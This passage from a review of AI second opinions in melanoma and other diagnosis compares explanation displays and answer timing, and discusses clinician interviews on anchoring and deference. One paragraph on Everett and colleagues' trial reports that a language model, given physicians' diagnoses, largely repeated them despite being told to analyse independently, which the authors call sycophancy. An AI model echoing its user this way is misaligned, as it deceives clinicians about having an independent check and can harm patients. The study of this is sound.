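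An explanation may also have little to do with how the software reached its answer. In the 2024 system, the features determined the diagnosis. For the eye-tracking study, the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis, which made the classifier more accurate. The diagnosis then no longer followed from the features by rule, but the screen still showed melanoma as predicted "because of" a feature. Language models can rely even less on the image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that one medical model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of 200 images in which researchers had hidden the lesion. A clinician who confirms that a named feature is present may therefore not have checked what the AI based its diagnosis on.

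*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) takes a different approach. The clinician chooses a possible diagnosis, and the program shows which features of the image count for it and which count against it. It measures this by the weight of evidence, which in its usual form is:

weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is with the diagnosis / how common it is without it)

Suppose blue-grey areas appear in 30% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions. The ratio is 6 and its logarithm is positive, so the feature counts towards melanoma. A clinician who chose "nevus" for the mole would see the blue-grey edge listed as evidence against that diagnosis, next to the even network that supports it. Showing both could correct the bias of an explanation that only supports the AI's answer, provided that the program detects the blue-grey area.

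Developers often test explanations by asking a few experts what they think of them. Both *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) and *VL-MedGuide* (2025) relied on three dermatologists' ratings of qualities such as clarity and trust. Such ratings can show that an explanation is readable, but not that it helps clinicians reject wrong answers. In the 2024 experiment, trust rose without a significant gain in accuracy.

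A better test would vary the answer and the explanation separately. Chanda and colleagues propose this for citations, and it would also work for lesion images. Dermatologists would record a diagnosis, then see a right or wrong answer with a sound explanation, a plausible but misleading one, or none. If they abandoned more right diagnoses after seeing wrong answers with misleading explanations than after seeing the same answers with no explanation, the explanations would be causing the additional harm. None of the melanoma experiments described here used this design, so they don't show how much a plausible explanation adds to the influence of a wrong answer.

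## Experiments on timing: the AI's answer before or after the clinician's

Experiments with skin photographs, animal X-rays and written case histories have compared the two orders directly. In each, final overall accuracy was about the same in either order. Seeing the AI's answer first made veterinary radiologists agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence for the same effect in people judging skin photographs is weaker.

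### The skin experiment

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared showing the AI's answer before and after participants gave their own diagnosis of skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The researchers collected participants' answers in 2024, using AI models from that time.

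| | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 | 320 |
| Task | Choose melanoma or nevus | Type up to three possible diagnoses | Same as physicians |
| Images each | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Images on which the AI was right | 10 | 9.5 on average | 9.5 on average |

All the images were ordinary photographs, half of light skin and half of dark. The physicians' images mostly showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears by itself), Lyme disease (an infection spread by ticks) and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells in the skin). Xu and colleagues chose these diseases because physicians in an earlier study had diagnosed them less accurately on dark skin. No dermatologist took part, nobody used dermoscopy, and the only people who judged moles had no medical training. The results therefore apply only indirectly to a dermatologist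 deciding whether to biopsy a mole.

Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with nothing else;
- the same with a heat map;
- the same with three similar images, all of which had the diagnosis that the AI was proposing; or
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

In this experiment, the similar images supported only the AI's answer, whereas the screen in the Vienna experiment gave all seven diagnoses equal space. GPT-4V received the classifier's answer and an instruction to give reasons for it, so it also wrote reasons for wrong answers.

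Xu and colleagues combined the four displays with two orders to make eight groups, and randomly assigned participants to them. Everyone judged each image twice. The human-first groups answered alone, then again with the AI's output on the screen. The AI-first groups answered with the AI's output on the screen, then again after it had disappeared. The human-first groups could therefore see the AI's answer when they gave their final one, while the AI-first groups had to remember it.

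### What the explanations did to lay people and physicians

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from nevi, which they recognised 11 percentage points more often. Their recognition of melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, for each display.

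| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This pattern is more consistent with the displays persuading clinicians to accept the AI's answer than with helping them check it.

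The written explanations had the best overall result, though the differences in overall gain were too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. This widening of the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was statistically significant. The explanations did best overall because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would do worse than the bare diagnosis once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

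Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for quality. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than equally poor heat maps or similar images. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI misclassified an atypical nevus as a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole was asymmetrical. Atypical nevi are often asymmetrical too, so a reader who checked the mole would have seen the asymmetry and felt surer of the wrong diagnosis.

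The physicians had a much harder task. Without AI, their leading diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and their list of three included the right diagnosis in 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points, to about 33% and 60%. In roughly a quarter of cases, physicians using the AI listed the right diagnosis but did not put it first. Listing three diagnoses seems to have let them add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own leading diagnosis.

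The accuracy of physicians' leading diagnoses rose most with the display that gave no explanation (25.8 points) and least with the written explanations (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance. But the written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when physicians worked without AI.

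### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall" in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published study.

However, the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas lay people started at about 70%. Each physician saw the AI make two or three mistakes. If half of the 153 physicians were in the human-first groups, and they did as well on the images the AI got wrong as on the rest, they gave about 22 right answers to those images on their own. That is five or six for each display, too few to show whether physicians keep a right answer when the AI disagrees.

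The scoring could also miss physicians who followed the AI's mistakes. Suppose a physician types "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease, sees the AI suggest eczema and switches to eczema. The physician's accuracy does not change, because both answers are wrong. Such switches were impossible in the lay people's task, which had only two possible answers, but they could be common when there are hundreds. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would reveal them.

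The comparison with medical students is more useful because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI did. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and lower among participants who knew more about skin.

But physicians' low accuracy also distorts this measure. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of the two or three relevant images about three-quarters of the time, and would then count as deferential. Lay people saw two wrong answers from the AI and were right about 70% of the time alone, so the equivalent figure for them is about 9%. The label is therefore close to its ordinary meaning for lay people, but for physicians it partly measures how well they know skin disease.

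The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the least skilled people defer most. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, compared with 72.5% for the rest. More skilled people are more likely to be right on at least one of the two cases the AI got wrong, so some difference would appear even if skill had no influence on how people treat advice.

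### What changed when the AI went first in the skin experiment

AI-first participants did much better in the first round because only they had the AI's help. After the second round, the AI-first and human-first groups were about equally accurate. The estimated difference in final accuracy was 0.5 points for lay people (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 points for physicians (−9.1 to 5.0). The interval for physicians is wide enough that the experiment could have missed a substantial effect on them.

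The AI-first groups reached this level after the AI's answer had disappeared from the screen, so removing it did not return them to the accuracy they would have had alone. The answer's lasting influence helped their scores because the AI was usually right, but it also means that an interface cannot recover an independent opinion by hiding the AI's answer and asking the clinician to think again.

Deference rose when the AI answered first. Among lay people, the deferential share averaged 8.4 percentage points higher than in the human-first groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for any display once the researchers controlled for other factors (p = 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, in the groups that saw language-model explanations.

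The 19-point increase amounts to only three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19 each. If every physician in two groups of that size had a 50% chance of being deferential, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. This gap was also the largest of four, and the largest of several gaps tends to look impressive even when all of them are due to chance.

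The preprint's abstract states the result more strongly, claiming that showing the AI's suggestions first "led to worse outcomes when the AI was incorrect for both groups". The main text supports this with the figures on deference, but does not compare accuracy between the two orders on the images where the AI was wrong. The main text also states that order "may not influence the final performance", yet the discussion calls the results "clear evidence" for a human-first workflow.

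The abstract could still be right about lay people, but the results don't establish that it is. If each of the additional deferential people misjudged one more of the two images that the AI got wrong, accuracy on those images would fall by about four points. A gain of less than one point on the other ten images would be enough to keep overall accuracy unchanged.

MIT's and Columbia DBMI's accounts of the *Nature Medicine* version are worded more carefully and don't repeat the claim about worse outcomes. MIT reports that people who see an explanation first tend to become more deferential. Columbia DBMI, quoting Xu, reports the same and adds that the pattern was particularly strong among physicians who saw language-model explanations. Both accounts favour having people form a diagnosis first, and MIT's suggests that the AI should then point out other conditions to consider.

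The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice was observed in the human-first order, in which they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The experiment does not show whether they would resist wrong advice if they saw the AI's answer first.

### Veterinary radiologists and the red triangle

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. The researchers chose images on which other radiologists had often disagreed, and took the majority view of 10 to 13 experts as the true answer for each finding.

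The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight marked their own findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could change their answers.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
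| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding they saw but the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*On findings that radiologists seldom dispute.

The difference in agreement looks small because most findings were absent and both groups agreed with the AI about those. A radiologist who marked nothing would have scored about 93%. The difference is clearer among the findings the AI flagged. It flagged about 145 of the 1,320 possible findings, so the six-point difference on those means that an AI-first radiologist accepted roughly nine more flags than a human-first one.

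Fogliato and colleagues used the 60% threshold to separate the effect of the triangle from the effect of the X-ray. A finding the AI rates at 58% should look much like one it rates at 62%, but only the second gets a triangle. AI-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings rated just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a 28-point jump. Human-first radiologists marked 25% and 40%, a 15-point jump. Some of the jump may reflect real differences between the findings, since the human-first group formed most of its answers before seeing any triangles. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a fairer estimate of how much extra influence the triangle had when it was shown from the start.

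If a dermatology screen shows the word "suspicious" above some threshold, and clinicians see it before making their own diagnosis, the person who sets the threshold may also be deciding which lesions the clinicians will find suspicious.

The extra agreement with the AI did little to improve accuracy. Only 52% of the AI's flags were correct, so a radiologist who indiscriminately accepted more of them would add about as many false findings as real ones. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the AI-first group did two points better when the AI was right and four points worse when it was wrong. The margins of error are about as large as these differences.

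The effect of order was also weaker on serious findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first accepted 76% of its flags for non-critical findings, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings. If dermatologists do the same, anchoring may be weaker on lesions that already worry them than on lesions that look harmless, where a missed melanoma is likely to be.

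The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The dermatologists in Küper's study also answered first, and they rejected most of the advice that contradicted them. One possible explanation is that going back over a finished X-ray with 33 findings is tedious. Fogliato and colleagues compare this to the effort of returning to a task after an interruption. A dermatologist who has given one diagnosis for one lesion has less to go back over, so this explanation applies better to the radiologists.

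The two groups also wanted a colleague's opinion in different situations. AI-first radiologists wanted one more often when they saw something the AI had not flagged, and the gap was wider for critical findings (22% against 9%). When the radiologist and the AI both marked a finding, human-first radiologists wanted another opinion slightly more often (3% against 1%). The AI-first group's behavior was therefore closer to Kempt and Nagel's rule, under which a physician consults a colleague only after disagreeing with the AI. These percentages come from few cases, though, and some radiologists never asked for an opinion.

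One possible explanation is that answering first makes people more attached to their answer. Another is that the radiologists who saw the AI's output first took it more seriously because they had used it while making up their minds. The second explanation fits their higher ratings of the AI, although with 19 participants the difference in usefulness ratings could be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, which had given mixed results. In one, recording an answer before seeing the AI's slightly improved predictions. In another, the order made no detectable difference. In a third, by Buçinca and colleagues, answering first reduced reliance on wrong AI advice.

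### Right answers that pathologists gave up

In most AI-first experiments, participants never answer alone, so researchers can't count the right answers that the AI led them to abandon. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) could count them in *Stuck on Suggestions* because they used the design of the pathology experiment on false confirmation described earlier, in which 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in the same images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a ten-second countdown.

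Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of 560 readings with AI, participants moved their estimate across the threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 readings and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The average estimate still came closer to the truth with AI. Many small improvements that don't cross the threshold can outweigh a few large errors in an average, but only errors that cross it change what happens to the patient.

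The 38 overturned answers make up 7% of all 560 readings. This is lower than the risk when the participant is initially right and the AI is wrong, because the 560 readings also include those in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. Similarly, dermatologists in the experiment by Maron and colleagues gave up 39% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, but this came to only about 4% of all readings.

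Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight each source had in the final answer:

final estimate ≈ constant + *w*₁ × own earlier estimate + *w*₂ × AI's estimate

| | Own earlier estimate (*w*₁) | AI's estimate (*w*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

They interpret the AI's weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring, but this figure probably overstates the effect. If a pathologist ignored the AI and judged each image afresh, the new estimate and the AI's would both tend to follow the true percentage. The AI's estimate would therefore help to predict the new one and would receive some weight in the equation, even though it had no influence. A group that judged the images twice without AI would show how much of the 0.44 comes from this, and how many of the 38 reversals were ordinary changes of mind.

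Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 in each condition, but it made them worse. The overturned estimates missed the truth by an average of 19 percentage points without a countdown and 28 with one. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Nobody answered immediately before seeing the AI's estimate, so the experiment did not test whether doing so would prevent reversals. The results do suggest that showing the AI's answer first is a bad idea in short appointments.

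### A language model as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a language model and written cases. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six case histories in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

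The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In both orders, it could produce a table that listed the physician's diagnoses beside its own, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each one. The 27 AI-first physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 human-first physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then had to decide whether to revise their answers.

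| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Human-first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first physicians did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. The AI alone did better than physicians without it, so an order that makes physicians agree with it more should raise their scores. With a less accurate AI, more agreement would help less or do harm.

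In this trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did change their minds. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The veterinary radiologists changed almost nothing. The tasks are very different, but so were the steps that followed the first answer. Everett and colleagues' system responded to the physician's reasoning point by point and required a decision to keep or revise the answer. The radiologists were shown a set of triangles and could move on without making that decision. Clinicians may therefore be more willing to revise a first answer when the screen gives them a specific reason to reconsider it.

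In this trial, the AI also anchored on the physician. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each order. When the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the AI-first order. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

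A dermatologist who types "probably a nevus" before a language model assesses the mole may get that diagnosis repeated back instead of a second opinion. A classifier that receives only the image does not have this problem. Software that uses a language model can address it by having the model analyse the lesion before it receives the clinician's diagnosis, then hiding the result until the clinician has recorded one.

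### What answering first gains and costs

The main reason to have the clinician answer first is to get an independent opinion, since none of these experiments found that this order raised overall accuracy. The clinic needs that opinion to judge how much the AI's agreement is worth. The skin experiment suggests that when clinicians see the AI's answer first, hiding it afterwards cannot restore their independence.

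The effect on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. In the X-ray experiment, on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, showing the AI first added two points when it was right and cost four when it was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, AI-first would have the better average whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the advantage would be less than one point:

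0.80 × 2 − 0.20 × 4 = 0.8

With an AI that was right 60% of the time, human-first would be ahead by 0.4 points. These are rough figures from a small study of dogs, but they illustrate why average accuracy is a poor way to choose between the orders. The small gain from AI-first would come from the many lesions the AI gets right, and the loss from the few it gets wrong. If those few include early melanomas that the AI mistakes for nevi, AI-first could slightly raise average accuracy while causing more melanomas to be missed.

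Having the clinician answer first can also take longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, human-first physicians spent 688 seconds on a case and AI-first physicians 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who had not followed the procedure, all in the human-first group, increased the difference to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it statistically significant. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image, though the human-first group felt the AI slowed them down. A dermatologist who already forms a diagnosis before turning to the software would need extra time only to record it.

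The more serious drawback is that clinicians become attached to their first answer. A clinician who writes "nevus" and keeps it when the AI correctly answers "melanoma" gains nothing from the second opinion. The radiologists kept about 95% of the answers that the AI contradicted, and they were less inclined to ask a colleague about the disagreement. The human-first order protects clinicians from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice, so a clinic that adopts it also needs a way to make them look again when the AI disagrees.

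Clinicians who answer first may also find the AI less worth consulting. The radiologists who answered first found it useful on half as many images as those who saw the AI's answer first, and they were somewhat less willing to use such a tool in their daily work. In Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI responded to the physicians' own reasoning, about 95% in both groups said they would use it in their jobs. Those physicians had volunteered for a study of AI and were probably keener on it than most. Still, the contrast suggests that clinicians may accept answering first if the AI then responds to what they wrote.

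## Interviews: how clinicians say they use a second opinion

Many experienced clinicians who look for melanoma say they already examine the lesion and reach a decision before looking at the AI's answer. At that point they mostly want reassurance, but an AI can reassure them about a wrong diagnosis as easily as a right one.

### Four ways of using the same answer

Partridge (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners with an interest in skin cancer, and seven melanographers (technicians who photograph patients' skin and pick out lesions for a doctor to see). Twenty-six were from Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used imaging systems with AI in reader studies or clinical work.

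The clinicians described four ways of using AI, which differ mainly in when they look at its answer. The last column of the table is inferred from the experiments above, not from the interviews.

| Use | When the clinician looks at the AI's answer | What the clinician wants from it | Mistakes it does least to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool among many | While weighing the evidence | One more piece of information | Giving the AI too much or too little weight |
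| Check | After deciding | Confirmation | Mistakes that the AI shares |
| Second opinion | After deciding, if still unsure | Help with a hard case | Mistakes the clinician feels sure about |
| Expert guide | Before making an assessment | Direction on which lesions are suspicious | Mistakes the AI makes |

Some clinicians described more than one use. Partridge does not count how many favoured each, so the interviews don't show how common each use is. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2025 survey of Australian dermatologists with a response rate of 16.2%, notes that there is still no consensus on which use is best.

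Clinicians who treat the AI as one tool weigh its answer alongside the patient's history, the other moles and the feel of the lesion. One dermatologist objected that software looks at an image, whereas a doctor looks at a patient with risk factors and 100 lesions. Several experienced clinicians doubted that they learned anything new from the tool. One general practitioner had used AI for years and seldom learned anything from it. A dermatologist whose system detected changes in moles said it circled so many trivial changes that staff turned the AI off and compared the photographs themselves.

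Others consult the AI only when they remain unsure. The Vienna experiment gives this some support, since the AI's probabilities helped experts only in such cases. But a dermatologist who feels certain that the mole with the blue-grey edge is a nevus would not consult the AI, even if that diagnosis were wrong.

Even in doubtful cases, the AI's answer may not change the clinician's decision. One dermatologist said that if a lesion still looked worrying, they would remove it even if the AI classified it as benign. A clinician who works this way can use the AI to catch more cancers but not to avoid unneeded surgery. A melanographer hoped that having a second opinion available would make assessments more thorough and accurate, and other clinicians thought it might spare some patients a biopsy.

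### Looking before pressing the button

Some clinicians deliberately make their first assessment without the AI. A general practitioner in Partridge's study described arranging research visits so that doctors examined every patient with a dermatoscope before running any AI analysis. A dermatologist warned that anyone who clicks the AI button too early will not find out what they would have thought of the lesion on their own.

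Haugsten, Vestergaard and Trettin (2023), in *Experiences Regarding Use and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Follow-Up of Atypical Moles*, heard a similar plan in focus groups with 14 doctors and nurses at a Danish hospital mole clinic. The clinic had a system that photographs the whole body and sorts moles into new, changed and unchanged. One doctor would first examine all the skin with a dermatoscope, then compare it with an overview photograph, and only then see what the system could add. Only three of the 14 had used this part of the system, so most were describing how they expected to work.

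A button that reveals the AI's opinion protects the clinician's first assessment only if the screen shows none of that opinion beforehand. A clinician who opens the sorted view to choose which moles to examine has already seen part of it, even if the malignancy scores are still hidden.

Recording a first diagnosis may also change dermatologists' routine more than it seems. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists and concluded that doctors working without AI do not separate a preliminary diagnosis from a final one. One participant said that looking at a mole with the naked eye before using a dermatoscope could lead to a different diagnosis. A screen that asks for the clinician's diagnosis before showing the AI's therefore has to specify whether to enter the impression from before or after dermoscopy. The one after dermoscopy is the fairer comparison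 if the software analyzes a dermoscopy image.

The same dermatologists also wanted AI to save them time, and some of their suggestions would show doctors its answer before they had formed their own. One liked the idea of software that scans the whole body and marks moles that might be melanoma. This could help a doctor find a lesion they would otherwise overlook, but the doctor would already know the AI's assessment when examining each marked mole.

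### Flags that prompt another look

Partridge's interviewees valued flags as a check on their own thoroughness. If the AI marked a lesion they had passed over, they saw this as a reason to make sure they had examined it properly. One dermatologist thought it would be good to know that the AI would prompt another look. Another said that AI made clinicians more vigilant, which was helpful as long as it did not turn into paranoia.

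Of everything in the interviews, these remarks come closest to showing that a second opinion can interrupt routine. But they describe what clinicians do after a flag, and the dermatologist who wanted the AI to insist was speaking hypothetically. No interviewee described the software catching a lapse in attention during a day of benign moles. The idea that AI could guard experts against fatigue is still an untested proposal from Anriot's team.

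Clinicians can also get used to flags. The Danish staff complained that their system marked an eyebrow or a change in lighting as a new or changed mole, and doctors had to sort out the errors. A clinician who gets as many false alarms as the PROVE-AI program produced may stop treating a flag as a reason to look carefully.

### The pleasure of agreement

Members of all three professions told Partridge they enjoyed seeing the AI confirm their decisions. One melanographer called it "a reassuring little friend in clinic" when a patient had many unusual moles. She thought it might occasionally catch something she had missed, but that this should not happen if she had done her part properly. A clinician with that expectation may take disagreement as a sign that the software is wrong.

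A dermatologist said that the AI reassured them whenever they thought a lesion was benign, and that it changed only their confidence. If both are wrong about such a lesion, the mistake is hard to detect, because lesions they agree are benign are seldom biopsied. A melanographer found the AI most reassuring for patients with many unusual moles, who are also among those at higher risk of melanoma.

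Agreement with the software may also lead dermatologists to trust it more than its accuracy justifies. A dermatologist in Göndöcs and Dörfler's study expected to rely on a tool more the longer it gave good predictions. In a clinic, many of the predictions that seemed good would be benign diagnoses that the dermatologist agreed with and no pathologist checked.

### Who relies on the tool most

Three experienced melanographers in Partridge's study had noticed new colleagues using the AI as a guide. Another said she had relied on it most when she started and still relied on it somewhat. Partridge links this reliance to newer staff's anxiety about missing a melanoma. Some clinicians also feared losing their own skills if they let the AI guide them.

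Melanographers choose which lesions a dermatologist sees, so their reliance on the AI can undermine a human-first rule for dermatologists. If a new melanographer accepts the AI's benign answer, the lesion may never reach the dermatologist who would have examined it independently. The clinic would have to apply the rule to the melanographer too.

The interviewees disagreed about who should use AI. Some thought it would help inexperienced clinicians most, while others thought only experts could recognise its errors. One dermatologist had at first held the former view but came to think that users need confidence and experience to know when to ignore the AI. Many experts, however, said they did not need AI to reach a decision. If only experts should use it but they do not need it, few clinicians would benefit. Partridge therefore questions whether experienced clinicians want to collaborate with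 AI or only to have it confirm their decisions.

Göndöcs and Dörfler also found that attitudes varied with experience. They sorted participants' preferences into three roles for the AI. A tool carries out a defined task, such as listing possible diagnoses with probabilities. An assistant learns the doctor's habits and prepares things without being asked. A colleague discusses the doctor's diagnosis and looks for anything the doctor missed.

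| Preferred role | Dermatologists | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 11 | 5 to 20, averaging 14 |
| Assistant | 3 | 2, 4 and 10 |
| Colleague | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Of these roles, the colleague is the closest to a second opinion that adds to a first impression. It also suits a design in which the doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion, because a colleague needs a diagnosis to criticise. The three dermatologists who wanted this role were among the least experienced, but three people are too few to show that beginners generally prefer it. None of the 17 interviewees had used AI with patients. The interviewer was also the operational director of the private clinic where 11 of them worked, which may have made them more positive about new technology.

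### What they want to know about the AI

Besides the reasons for a particular diagnosis, the dermatologists in Göndöcs and Dörfler's study wanted to know who had designed the system, how it worked, and whether its developers fed the outcomes of past cases back into it. Many accepted that they might never understand how the system had reached a particular answer. A dermatologist in Partridge's study also wanted to know about the training and test images, sensitivity, specificity, and limitations.

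Heat maps and named features explain single answers and do not provide this information. With figures on how often the software misses melanomas, and which kinds it misses, clinicians could at least judge how much a benign answer should reassure them. The interviews show only that dermatologists want such figures, and clinicians might still ignore them when judging a lesion.

### Reactions to prototypes

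Dermatologists who comment on a prototype can react to an actual screen rather than the idea of AI, but researchers have often asked them about things other than anchoring. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, three dermatologists reviewed one report on the system and five on individual lesions, and answered questions about clarity, trust and usefulness. They liked the system's measurements of asymmetry, border and colour, partly because these agreed with their own intuition.

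Helenason, Ekström and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real consultation in *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, where they had 15 doctors use a melanoma tool on a simulated patient and then interviewed them. But these doctors worked in primary care and may want more guidance than dermatologists would.

The most direct comments on reducing anchoring come from ophthalmologists. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), researchers showed a prototype with three ways of reducing anchoring to six ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital who already had an AI system at work. They objected that the extra time spent on each image would cancel out the AI's efficiency gains, and that its suggestions could seem to correct doctors instead of supporting them.

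Both objections could apply to a human-first screen in dermatology. Appointments at the Danish mole clinic lasted 15 minutes, and staff estimated that the full AI-supported examination would take at least 30. Photography would take up most of that time, and recording one diagnosis takes far less. The feeling of being corrected may be harder to avoid, because a clinician who types "nevus" and then sees "melanoma" may feel graded. The system in Everett and colleagues' trial may have reduced that feeling by listing points of agreement as well as disagreement, and physicians were willing to use it.

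The clinicians interviewed by Partridge and by Göndöcs and Dörfler said little about neutral layout. They discussed the AI's role and timing, but not how much of the screen its answer should take up. The case for a neutral layout rests on more general arguments. For example, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* suggests that highlighting several likely diagnoses could keep a doctor from fixating on one.

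*Domain 2*, the protocol for a skin-cancer study, sets out a way to ask clinicians about this more directly. Participants diagnose lesions on two kinds of screen:

- *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid* describes a screen that gives the AI's diagnosis and the evidence for and against it.
- *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid* describes one where the user picks any of seven diagnoses and sees the evidence for and against that choice.

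Participants then compare the screens and say what evidence they found in the image themselves. Asking for their own evidence matters because the software's evidence can be irrelevant. One of its seven features is hair, and *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives dense hair over a lesion as an example of evidence that a clinician should ignore.

Participants in the study by Haugsten and colleagues gave the clearest account of how AI can add to a first impression. They said that comparing a mole with an earlier photograph could show that it had changed, even if it looked benign on examination. They thought this was especially helpful for patients whose moles all look irregular. The earlier photograph gives the clinician new evidence, whereas a classifier's label is another reading of the image the clinician has already seen.

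### What clinicians say and what they do

Interviews are good evidence of how clinicians intend to work, what they object to and which steps would disrupt an appointment. They cannot show whether the AI influenced a diagnosis, because people may not notice when they have been anchored. A dermatologist who saw the AI's answer first may sincerely believe they would have said "nevus" anyway. Checking this requires recording the dermatologist's diagnosis before showing them the AI's answer, as in the reader experiments.

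In other respects, the clinicians' accounts fit the experimental results well. They said agreement made them more confident, and the dermatologists in Maron's study became more confident even in wrong diagnoses when the AI gave the same diagnosis. Experts said they relied on their own judgement, and the dermatologists in Küper's study did so. The interviewees presented this independence as a safeguard and said much less about the useful corrections it leads clinicians to reject.

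Clinicians also describe themselves as more cautious than they may be in practice. One of Göndöcs and Dörfler's participants said they would remove a mole they thought was a nevus if the AI classified it as melanoma, and most dermatologists in the survey cited by *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* said a benign AI result would not deter them from doing a biopsy. Yet the dermatologists in Maron's study sometimes switched their diagnosis to "nevus" on the AI's advice. The survey answers could still be accurate, since a dermatologist can change a diagnosis and still do a biopsy, but benign advice influenced these dermatologists' diagnoses more than such answers would suggest.

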